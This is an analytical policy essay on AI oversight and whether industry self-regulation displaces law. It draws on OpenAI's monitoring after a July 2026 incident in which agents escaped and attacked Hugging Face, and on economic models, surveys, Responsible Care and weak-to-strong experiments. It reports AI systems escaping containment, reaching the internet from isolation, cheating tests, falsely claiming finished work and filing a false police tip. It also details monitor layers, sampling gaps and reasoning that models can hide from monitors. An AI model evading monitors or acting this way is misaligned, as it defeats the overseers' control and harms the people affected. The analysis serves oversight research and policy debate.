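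OpenAI wrote that before the incident it had monitored "many" of its frontier runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, and "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. The technical report describes the earlier monitoring more narrowly, as focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Neither document quantifies these phrases.

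OpenAI had left off other safeguards during the tests because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks dangerous requests, since the filter would hide some of the models' abilities, but not to leave out a monitor, which can run without changing the result unless it finds something serious enough to stop the test.

OpenAI then widened its coverage in stages. OpenAI's own account of the incident includes the August rule, and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, gives the coverage OpenAI described on 29 October.

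| Date | What OpenAI said it monitored | What that left out |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | Many frontier training runs; most internal use of coding agents | The evaluations in the incident |
| August 2026 | All training and evaluations with tools for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level; for Astra-class models, all other use of tools too | Weaker models, and other uses of models at Sol's level |
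| 29 October 2026 | All training runs, evaluations and tool use for models at or above Astra's level; most work by models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal Codex traffic | Some work by the models between those levels, and part of customers' use |
| 18 November 2026 | Most internal and external deployment, including all internal deployment with tools | Some external deployment |

Summaries of these statements can easily omit the exceptions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI monitored all frontier training runs and evaluations, without mentioning the distinction between levels of model. The November promise to monitor "all internal deployments" is also easy to misread. OpenAI divides its work into research, internal deployment (employees using models for practical tasks) and external deployment,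 so the promise does not cover an experiment in the research stage, where the July incident began. The August rule is better evidence about that stage.

In June 2026, OpenAI could have truthfully told a committee that it used chain-of-thought monitoring, but a member who assumed that the monitors covered the company's most dangerous tests would have been wrong. The third part of the four-part test is therefore whether the developer used the method in the way the citation implied.

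Lehane's claim of 9 September is better supported, because by then company rules required monitoring wherever Astra used tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI added that requirement after deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. METR and Redwood could not have confirmed his claim, because they assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July.

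Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, contrasted the July gap with the company's earlier statements that monitoring internally deployed AI systems is important. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't prove that the company broke a promise, because OpenAI could have faithfully monitored its employees' use of models while leaving a research test unmonitored.

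A smaller episode earlier that year followed the same course. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests, and the company suspended access. Many of the existing controls checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to something the user would never have approved. Debate faces the same problem with Pfau's imagined research adviser, whose harmless answers add up to sabotage. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

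OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the long-running model several weeks earlier. That statement is compatible with the attack because it covered only one model in one setting. An official who read it as a statement about OpenAI's safeguards in general would have been badly misinformed.

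### How closely does it look?

A workload can count as monitored even if no person or language model ever reads the reasoning in it. Diario TI describes a system with four layers, in which the cheapest check comes first:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
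2. A reviewing model reads the recent conversation, the chain of thought and the use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case, with access to the agent's whole history.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The chain of thought first matters at the second layer, where the reviewing model receives whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the remaining traffic. OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

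If the probes miss one kind of misbehaviour entirely, a single episode of it has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewing model. If it happens in 20 episodes, and OpenAI selects each one independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewing model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After 60 episodes it is about 95%. Random sampling is therefore a sensible way to discover a recurring problem, but it gives little protection against a single serious act. The reviewing model also has to recognise the misbehaviour in the episodes it receives.

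Someone also has to act on an alert. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity that set off a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This expectation addresses a failure that more monitoring alone would not have fixed. One OpenAI team noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who led the response in early July did not understand their significance.

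### Tests of the monitors

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident with its newer monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

While investigating the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. If the monitor in the replay included those improvements, the test shows that OpenAI closed a known gap, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, which may look different.

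The earlier test of the long-running model has similar limits. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. But the model did not always repeat its original behaviour, so some replays may have been easier than the original cases.

A real incident in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI is again the only source, but this time it did not choose the case or know the answer in advance. The incident also indicates that monitors were running on training by then, as the August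 rule required.

The inspection by METR and Redwood was less positive. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each group found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. In three weeks, two researchers found faults that OpenAI's published tests had not revealed, which is a strong argument for outside inspections.

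### Can monitors still read the reasoning?

Wider coverage helps only if the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and says that a more capable monitor can increase it, while a model whose reasoning is harder to understand can reduce it.

Researchers can test how well a model controls its reasoning by asking it to alter that reasoning, for example by working through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A low score is good because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported, as an encouraging result, that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The accompanying study of more than 13 models found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made models much worse at controlling their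 reasoning.

OpenAI later reported a less reassuring result for Astra. The new model controlled its reasoning in 60.9% of test cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The March figure is not directly comparable, because it came from longer chains of reasoning, which are harder for models to control. But the three later figures all come from chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Astra's rate is about 36 times that of GPT-5.5 Thinking.

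Following an instruction to alter reasoning is different from deciding to hide something, and OpenAI said the results do not mean that Astra routinely deceives users. But at its highest reasoning settings, Astra completed some simulated attacks without writing any reasoning, so a chain-of-thought monitor would have had only its actions to examine.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on reading its reasoning, a model that reveals less would also produce fewer of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which other evidence showed whether the model had misbehaved.

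OpenAI has taken some steps to protect the method. It says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, since a model that loses reward for incriminating reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out. It has promised to report monitorability in the system cards published with future frontier reasoning models, for as long as the property remains important to its safety strategy. Without that reporting, outsiders would not know how far Astra's score had risen. OpenAI is also releasing test data and code so other developers can measure monitorability.

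### Automated alignment researchers

Systems like those the Superalignment team planned to build are already partly in use. Bowkis and colleagues cite existing projects in which agents improve a model's scores on alignment measures, create test environments and monitor other models. In the early stage of automation they describe, people still set the direction and interpret the results.

They are concerned with the later stage, when agents take over that judgement, and they assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. They argue that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically wrong in some ways. If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may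 not think to look for.

Correct experiments can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all five pass it is about 0.03% (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 20% if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Agents that share training data and a design are especially likely to share assumptions, so a large amount of AI-generated evidence may be much weaker than it appears.

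Current models already give some grounds for worry. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can now catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to become harder as the work becomes more complex.

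Their paper argues that automated assessments could go wrong, but it does not show that any developer has already released a model based on a flawed one. Some of their premises are open to dispute. They hold that alignment research cannot rely on trial and error, because one overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a catastrophically misaligned system. OpenAI drew nearly the opposite lesson from its long-running model, arguing that limited, closely watched use reveals problems that no fixed set of tests can anticipate. OpenAI's approach is reasonable while mistakes remain recoverable, but it is less reassuring if a model can do serious damage on first use, and after July nobody can dismiss that possibility for internal tests.

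### Why leave a method unused?

The plainest reason to limit monitoring is the computing power it takes. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers. When only a small part of a company's activity seems dangerous, the company will be tempted to monitor just that part and hope it has identified it correctly. Oversight also slows people down. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative, and has kept adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

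Weak results are a better explanation than cost for why a developer might not use debate. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing protocols may fail for automated alignment research because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. Putting an unreliable method into a product could be worse than leaving it out, since staff might trust it. Weak-to-strong training is mainly intended for future use, so a developer whose staff can still judge most of a model's work has less need to rely on a weak supervisor.

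Defenders of this research reply that it has to be done before it is needed, because nobody can develop a method in the weeks after a crisis. OpenAI's experience supports them. About five weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own models, the company was requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools at Sol's level and above. It could do so because it already had working monitors, and it wrote that many of the methods it was now applying more widely had been in development well before the incident. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards, the case for early research is even stronger.

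This is a good reason to study debate years before any product depends on it, and it means that not using a method is not in itself evidence of bad faith. But it does not justify telling an official that unfinished research protects the public today. It also does not excuse OpenAI for failing to run its monitors on the tests in July, when they already worked. Early results can also go out of date. Baker and colleagues worked with o3-mini, and a method that worked on its reasoning may work less well on Astra's.

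A developer can make the defence easier to believe by stating in advance when it will start using a method. OpenAI's August rule does this by tying monitoring to a model's level of capability. The rule came after the incident, but outsiders can hold the company to it when the next model arrives.

### What outsiders cannot see

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two groups had agreed to this, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed list of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it, but it also prevents legislators from learning whether those weaknesses were minor or fundamental.

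Other missing facts would be safer to publish. OpenAI has described its coverage in words such as "many" and "most", without percentages. It has reported how fast its monitors reacted to particular incidents, but not how often they miss misbehaviour that testers have planted. Not For Private Gain adds that the public does not know whether the OpenAI board's safety committee had heard about the earlier containment failures before July.

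Companies have disclosed little even when asked directly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, sent developers a detailed questionnaire. Asked how many technical staff worked on each safety team, OpenAI replied that it had "multiple teams" without giving numbers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, said the information was confidential. xAI gave a much more useful answer, reporting three people on one team and one on another, though such small numbers do not reflect well on the company.

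The institute also asked how far each company had put its safety framework into practice. All three chose "implementation in progress" over an option for companies that had put most of their framework into operation. OpenAI had described its Preparedness Framework at length to the Paris summit that February, and officials there could easily have assumed that the whole framework was already in operation. OpenAI revised the framework in April, which may partly explain its answer.

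It is similarly unclear what OpenAI means by "safety case". On 29 September 2026, it published guidelines for safer training that called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. Seven weeks later, it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. The company may have made quick progress, or it may have begun to use the term for something less demanding, a kind of borrowing from engineering that Khlaaf and Myers West warned about. An outsider can't tell which without reading one of the safety cases.

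## Does visible self-regulation reduce support for law?

Outsiders can easily see that a developer has safety methods but can seldom check how well they work. If merely seeing that these methods exist makes people less supportive of a law, published research and public promises could hold off legislation even if no official cites them. Economists have modelled how this could happen, and political scientists have tested the idea in experiments on environmental policy. The evidence on AI comes mostly from opinion surveys and from what has happened to companies' own promises, including an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

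### Volunteering just enough

Campaigning for a law takes time and money. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) examines how this affects regulation. In its economic model, people campaign only if the law would improve enough on what they already have, so an industry can forestall the law by restraining itself until a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to its supporters, a campaign costs them 30, and a campaign always succeeds. If the industry does nothing, supporters campaign and end up with 70. If it adopts voluntary measures that they believe are worth 75, the law would add only 25, less than the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. If the measures are in fact worth 75, supporters are 5 better off than if they had campaigned. But if the measures are worth only 40, the law would have added 60 at a cost of 30, and supporters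 have missed a net gain of 30.

| Supporters believe the measures are worth | The measures deliver | Do supporters campaign? | Supporters end up with | With accurate beliefs they would have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | 70 | 70 |
| 75 | 75 | No | 75 | 75 |
| 75 | 40 | No | 40 | 70 |
| 40 | 75 | Yes | 70 | 75 |

When supporters can see the quality of the voluntary measures, the industry can stop their campaign only by offering measures worth at least 70 to them, which is what they would have had from the law after paying for the campaign. Companies may gain as well, if the voluntary measures cost them less than obeying the law would. This is why self-regulation can be the better outcome in the model.

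False claims remove that guarantee, because supporters decide whether to campaign based on what they believe, then live with what the companies deliver. Dana and Nadler (2019) attach the same condition in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, saying that voluntary action that displaces law can be beneficial, but only if it is genuine and not greenwashing. The guarantee can fail even if nobody lies, because a voter who hears that a company monitors its models, but doesn't know how much misbehaviour the monitors miss, can easily overestimate how much they catch.

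The voter can also underestimate how well a company's oversight works, as in the last row of the table, where supporters spend 30 to gain 25. A company whose oversight works better than people think therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders inspect that oversight.

An industry must volunteer more to prevent a campaign for a law when the campaign is more likely to succeed. Suppose the law is worth 100 to its supporters and a campaign costs them 30. If the campaign has an even chance of success, voluntary measures worth 40 to supporters are enough to stop it, because half of the remaining 60 equals the cost. If the chance is below 30%, supporters won't campaign even if the industry does nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this link in companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies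 cut their releases when the threat grew.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how companies, activists and regulators respond to one another over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A few years' delay may be tolerable when the harm is gradual, but it is much harder to accept if, as some AI researchers fear, a single mistake could be irreversible.

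### Experiments on people who ask for rules

In the economic model, people weigh costs and benefits correctly given what they believe. Real voters may ignore voluntary action, or see it as an admission that something is wrong and want a law even more. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voluntary action affects support for regulation among voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped them reach the activists.

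The researchers presented each group with voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to limit some harm they cause, and measured support for government regulation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

The result for officials matters most to the charge of safety-washing. As the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic show, there is rarely direct evidence that a legislator relied on a company's research. But if officials in an experiment want less regulation after learning of a voluntary programme, such reliance becomes a more plausible explanation when officials hold back from regulating in practice, though the experiment doesn't prove it in any particular case. The result for activists is perhaps more surprising, since people who give their time to a cause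 might be expected not to be won over by a modest offer.

It makes sense that full participation matters, because a law can bind companies that stay out of a voluntary programme. For AI, this suggests that an industry-wide pledge should reassure people more than one developer's experiment with debate or AI-written critiques. If so, critics who worry that self-regulation will forestall law should pay more attention to joint commitments than to research papers.

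Other differences make it risky to apply the result to AI. A voluntary environmental programme is meant to reduce a familiar harm, such as pollution, whereas a paper on scalable oversight describes a possible way to supervise future systems. People may find the paper less reassuring because it seems remote, or more reassuring because they can't judge it. They also hear AI companies' promises alongside news of accidents and objections from critics. Someone who read about OpenAI's monitoring in the same week as the attack on Hugging Face may well have wanted more legislation afterwards.

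### What surveys on AI can and can't tell us

The largest relevant experiment on AI addresses a related question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

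Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first had the largest effect on people's choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety first. The preference for government over company control was roughly 3 points. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference. When the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, respondents across all countries showed no clear preference either way.

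Given these results, companies may have some ability to forestall law. On average, respondents rated even the proposals that put companies in charge above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which suggests that many people would accept self-regulation if they believed it would make AI safe. But respondents who trusted technology companies were no less supportive of regulating AI than those who did not. If companies weakened the demand for regulation by winning trust, we would expect trust to go with lower support. The finding about trust is only a correlation, though, and someone who says AI "requires regulation" may be happy for companies to do the regulating.

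Americans favour government oversight by wider margins when a poll states the alternatives bluntly. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Respondents preferred required safety review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Forced choices like these tend to produce bigger gaps than comparisons in which several features vary at once.

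One question in that survey comes closer to showing how a milder measure can replace a stricter one. Asked about a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters supported banning it. When the AI Policy Institute offered the same data centre with mandatory safeguards as the alternative, support for a ban fell to 38%. Many supporters of a ban would evidently accept something less strict. However, a company that offered the same safeguards voluntarily might win over far fewer people, given how strongly voters preferred required review.

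Suspicion of the companies could limit the effect further. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a survey of American adults, 43% said the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly to protect the public. Another 33% said they didn't know enough to answer, and companies may have the most influence over this group.

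None of these surveys compares people who have just learned about a voluntary commitment with similar people who have not. A direct test would randomly assign respondents to three groups. The first would read nothing about self-regulation, the second would read about a company's oversight research, and the third would also read about the limits of that research, such as which work the company leaves unmonitored. If support for a binding law were lower in the second group than in the other two, support would be falling because the research was overstated. If support were low in the third group too, people would be making an informed choice to accept a voluntary measure, which is much harder to object to.

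### Responsible Care

The chemical industry gives the best evidence on whether a well-known self-regulation programme delivers what people think it does. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the previous decade. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, did the most damage to the industry's reputation. In polls, only people living near a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so even careful companies suffered for the failures of others.

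The association required its members, about 180 companies, to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive, which no outside inspector had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

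Such a programme might still work. Executives could shame companies that lagged behind at meetings, members could teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution, and new habits could spread through the industry. But it might also attract companies with poor records that wanted to hide among better ones, and members could take credit without doing the work. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because membership makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

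King and Lenox compared members with non-members, and their results depended on the statistical model. In one model, members reduced pollution more slowly than other companies. In the other, which better accounted for differences between companies that joined and those that did not, membership had no statistically significant effect. The student newspaper *Duke Chronicle* reported only the more damaging result, that members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

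The programme's effect is hard to measure because companies chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if companies struggling to cut pollution joined to get advice, and better than it was if companies already about to cut pollution joined to get credit. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, uses data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicts whether a company would join from the circumstances of its other plants. If Dow Chemical came under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it would have more reason to join, and joining would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. Pressure in New Jersey should not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so any difference there is more likely to come from the programme. This assumes that companies do not cheaply copy cleaner technology from one plant to another.

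They found that members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%. For comparison, the average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year.

A simple comparison would have given the opposite impression. In the 1990s this measure of air pollution fell by 11.8% a year among members and by only 2.6% among non-members. A legislator could have drawn the wrong conclusion from those two numbers even if the association had published them accurately. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures that are open to the same misreading. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), for instance, lists a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 without a comparison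 with non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their conclusion to programmes without outside certification or penalties. Responsible Care introduced outside certification in 2002, and they did not study what happened afterwards. Self-regulation in the nuclear power industry already had force by then because a public authority could act on what the industry's self-regulatory body found. King and Lenox note that this body twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

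Neither study of pollution measured whether Responsible Care reduced the demand for law, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite two pieces of relevant evidence. Policymakers had described the programme as effective and recommended it to other industries, despite little evidence about its performance. The researcher Michael Givel, drawing on the association's formerly confidential documents, argued that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Nobody has comparable documents from AI companies. The programme did not prevent all regulation, since the Clean Air Act required many of the same plants to install strict pollution controls.

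Like the early version of Responsible Care, the AI industry's voluntary commitments mostly concern what companies do, such as running tests or setting up safety teams, and rarely the results they must achieve. Researchers could show that Responsible Care was ineffective only because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases. There is no equivalent public record of how often AI models evade their monitors, so a similarly ineffective AI programme could keep its good reputation for much longer.

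### When a voluntary promise has a penalty

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that a law can also do harm by stopping work whose benefits outweigh its risks. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument with a mathematical model of two developers racing for a large prize. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and raise the chance of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

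Let *s* be how many times faster a developer moves without precautions, and *p* the probability of disaster if it wins that way. When the prize is large, the smaller costs and benefits along the way hardly matter. Two careless developers then do better on average than two careful ones if (1 − *p*) × *s* is greater than 1. The temptation to be careless lasts longer than that, however, because a careless developer racing a careful one can take the whole prize. For the case where *s* is 1.5, the model has three ranges:

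- If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, careless development is better for the two developers together, and it is also what they choose.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would both be better off being careful, but competition drives them to be careless.
- Above about 78%, they choose to be careful without any outside pressure.

A penalty for all careless development helps in the middle range but reduces the total benefit in the lowest one. A regulator would need to know which range applied, which is often impossible while a technology is new. Han and colleagues propose letting developers promise each other to take precautions. The agreement takes effect only if both sides accept it, and either the other developer or an outside institution punishes anyone who accepts and then cheats. A developer that openly refuses faces no penalty. In their simulations, this arrangement improved safety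 in the middle range without suppressing beneficial risk-taking in the lowest one.

The agreement in the model is voluntary only in that developers choose whether to join. Once they join, they face a penalty for breaking it. The model gives no reason to expect a pledge to work if companies can drop it without penalty. Companies would also need a way to catch each other cheating, so they would again face the problem of inspecting oversight that outsiders cannot see.

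The model also counts only the developers' own gains and losses, which is why a one-in-three chance of disaster can come out as worth taking. Suppose a careful developer earns 1, a careless one earns 1.5 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs other people 10. Careless development then benefits society as a whole only if the risk is below about 4%. The larger the harm to outsiders, the smaller the range of risks for which a law could be too strict. The argument about over-regulation is therefore strongest for AI products whose failures mainly hurt the company and its willing customers, and weakest for the catastrophic risks that scalable oversight is meant to address.

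### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down.

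This reasoning resembles the behaviour of the cautious developers in Han and colleagues' model, who take precautions only when their rival has agreed to do so. A company that pauses while others carry on loses a great deal and may not make the world much safer. That is a reasonable defence of the change, and also an argument for a rule binding every leading developer, which would remove the company's reason for not pausing.

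The change illustrates how supporters of a law can lose by relying on a voluntary promise, even when nobody lies and the company keeps the promise until withdrawing it. Suppose the law in the earlier example is worth 10 a year for ten years, and a voluntary promise delivers 7.5 a year. Supporters expect 75 in total and do not campaign. If the company withdraws the promise after four years, they have received 30. They can then campaign for a law worth 60 over the remaining six years. After subtracting 30 for the campaign, their total is 60, compared with 70 if they had campaigned at the start.

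In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called the policy "an effective means" of managing risk. Legislators who gave weight to that description were relying on a document that Anthropic could rewrite on its own, as it did 19 months later. The policy was at least specific enough for outsiders to see what had changed, unlike OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute.

### The White House accord

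In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. The agreement is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, an Associated Press report. The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The Associated Press reported at the time that the agreement also covers outside auditors and board committees. Trump said afterwards that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". When reporters asked how the government would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly.

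The accord covers most of the leading American developers at once, and this breadth was the feature that mattered most in the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues. It is also vaguer than the commitments that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. According to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, those contained specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks. The new promises are therefore harder to break and harder to assess. An outsider can check whether a company published a promised report, but can't easily check whether an internal team is monitoring progress well.

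Myers West told the Associated Press that self-regulation had consistently failed to ensure that companies keep "their house in order". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warned that companies can put undue pressure on evaluators, whether in-house or external. Among the signatories, Anthropic was already bringing in independent evaluators, and OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

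The accord is not to blame for the lack of federal regulation, because Trump opposed new rules long before it. He repealed a Biden-era order on AI risks on the first day of his second term. His administration then cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation. In terms of the model by Maxwell and colleagues, the companies did not have to offer much because a campaign for a federal law already had a poor chance of success. The 2023 commitments, which companies made to a president more willing to regulate, were worded more strictly. This fits the same pattern, but two agreements are too few to establish it.

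If the accord prevents a law, the effect is more likely to appear in Congress or the states, where legislators were still pressing for regulation in October. It would be good evidence if a legislator dropped a bill and gave the accord as the reason. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which it confirmed after the signing, is not strong evidence either way, because an agency can enforce existing consumer law whatever the companies promise.

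The White House's response to one incident shows how easily people can mistake a voluntary arrangement for a legal one. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House said that notifying the authorities and fixing the problem were "not optional" and called this a national security obligation. But Anthropic had disclosed the incident voluntarily, and the White House's statement, as the Los Angeles Times reported it, cited no law requiring disclosure. A legislator who took the statement literally might conclude that companies already had a legal duty to report incidents and that no new law was needed.

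Pollsters could look for an effect on the public by repeating their earlier questions. The AI Policy Institute's June poll, taken more than three months before the signing, found a large majority for required review. If the same question now produced a much smaller majority, the accord might be one reason. But the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' other disclosures have happened since then and probably pushed opinion the other way. Only an experiment that told some people about the accord and not others could separate its effect from the effect of those events.

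## Do published demonstrations strengthen or weaken the case for binding rules?

If a developer publishes an experiment in which an oversight method partly works, legislators who oppose regulation can cite it as evidence that the industry is solving the problem, and those who support regulation can cite it as evidence that the problem is still unsolved. Both may be describing it accurately. How much the experiment should count for either side depends on what the law would require and whom it would bind. In 2026 members of Congress proposed many AI safety laws, but they mostly justified them by citing incidents and expert warnings, and hardly ever mentioned oversight experiments.

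### The weak-to-strong experiments

If people ever have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, their feedback will contain mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a model can learn to do better than a supervisor like that. These were the Superalignment team's experiments, in which a small model stands in for people and a large one for the future system. For each task the researchers took three measurements:

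1. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak score.
2. They trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They trained the large model separately on correct answers, to find out how well it could do the task. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated what they called the performance gap recovered:

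performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Say the small model scores 60% and the large model could score 90%. If the large model reaches 75% after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, or 50%. A result of 0% means the large model did no better than the small one, and 100% means the small model's mistakes didn't lower the large model's score.

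A large model has already learned much from text, so its supervisor may only need to show it which task to do. But it may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, the large models almost always beat their supervisors, though the size of the improvement varied widely by task. In the reward-modelling task, which used OpenAI's own ChatGPT data, the model had to predict which answers people preferred.

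| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even against the labels |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of gradually larger models, each labelling data for the next |
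| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without preference labels, though a large gap remained |

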